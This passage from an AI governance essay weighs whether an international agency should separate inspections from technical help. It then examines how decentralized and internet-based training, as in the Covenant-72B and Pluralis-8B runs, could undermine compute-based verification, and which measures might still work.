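With separate bodies, the easy work need not wait for the hard work. The UN's scientific panel already does much of the first job, although the United States and China have accepted neither limits nor inspectors. Separation would also protect secrets. Inspectors who have seen a company's training records should not share an office with staff whose job is to spread AI technology.

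The argument for a single agency is that it can offer governments technical help in exchange for accepting inspections. Wasil and colleagues find that the IAEA and the OPCW both use such help to attract members, and governments in this year's UN consultations put it first. If a separate body gave this help unconditionally, the inspectorate would have less to offer. Two bodies could still keep the bargain if the treaty made the help conditional on a clean inspection report.

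The nuclear regime is made up of several institutions. The IAEA came first, the NPT gave it most of its work 13 years later, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group handles exports separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises Haydn Belfield's plan for AI, which copies this pattern with domestic rules based on compute, an agency like the IAEA, a "Secure Chips Agreement" like the NPT, and a public-private partnership among American allies to build frontier AI. The partnership could undermine the rest of the plan, because China would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States and its allies pooled their efforts to stay ahead. Several linked bodies seem better than one, provided that the inspectorate does not belong to one side's AI project.

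### If training no longer needed large sites

Most of these choices assume that frontier training needs a large, visible site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways that could change. A large company could spread one training run over several of its own data centres, or many volunteers could pool their computers over the internet.

Decentralized training would cause an agency little trouble. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart and finds it feasible. But each site would still be enormous, and Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

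Training over the internet is a greater threat to inspection, but it is much harder. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant train separately for a while and then send only a compressed summary of the changes.

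These methods now work at a modest scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, each using at least eight advanced chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres by 2023, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. *Agora* (July 2026) describes a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The run was 63% as efficient as one in a data centre, and no contributor ever held the whole model.

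Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so the computing involved is easy to estimate:

- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations
- Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

Both training runs would have needed approval under MIRI's draft, but neither would have been banned. Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 of the compute that a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow.

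Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. An internet run could still concern an agency without reaching the frontier. Suppose some dangerous ability needs 10^27 operations today, and that requirement falls threefold each year. Internet runs would meet it in under two years if they kept growing 20-fold a year. The growth rate is the weaker assumption, because Pluralis-8B came four months after Covenant-72B and used about a twentieth of the computing.

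If training did scatter across many small sites, inspections of large sites would fail first, along with any exemption for small ones. Approval before training would then cover only the developers who applied for it. Lowering the limit faster would not help, because inspectors could not see who exceeded it. Barnett thinks controls on compute would become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

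A chip registry would stay useful for longer, because spreading a training run across many sites wastes computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a run at one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that limits on cluster size would not be enough alone, but that chip registries, limits on memory, whistleblower schemes and inspections could together make such training possible to monitor. National law would also remain partly effective, since companies organised both of the 2026 runs in public.

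Scher and colleagues would restrict research that undermines verification, and research on scattered training is an obvious candidate. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing these methods, so a restriction would come late. Incident reporting, scientific assessment and safety standards for companies with customers would still work if training were scattered, because none of them depends on the size of a training site.
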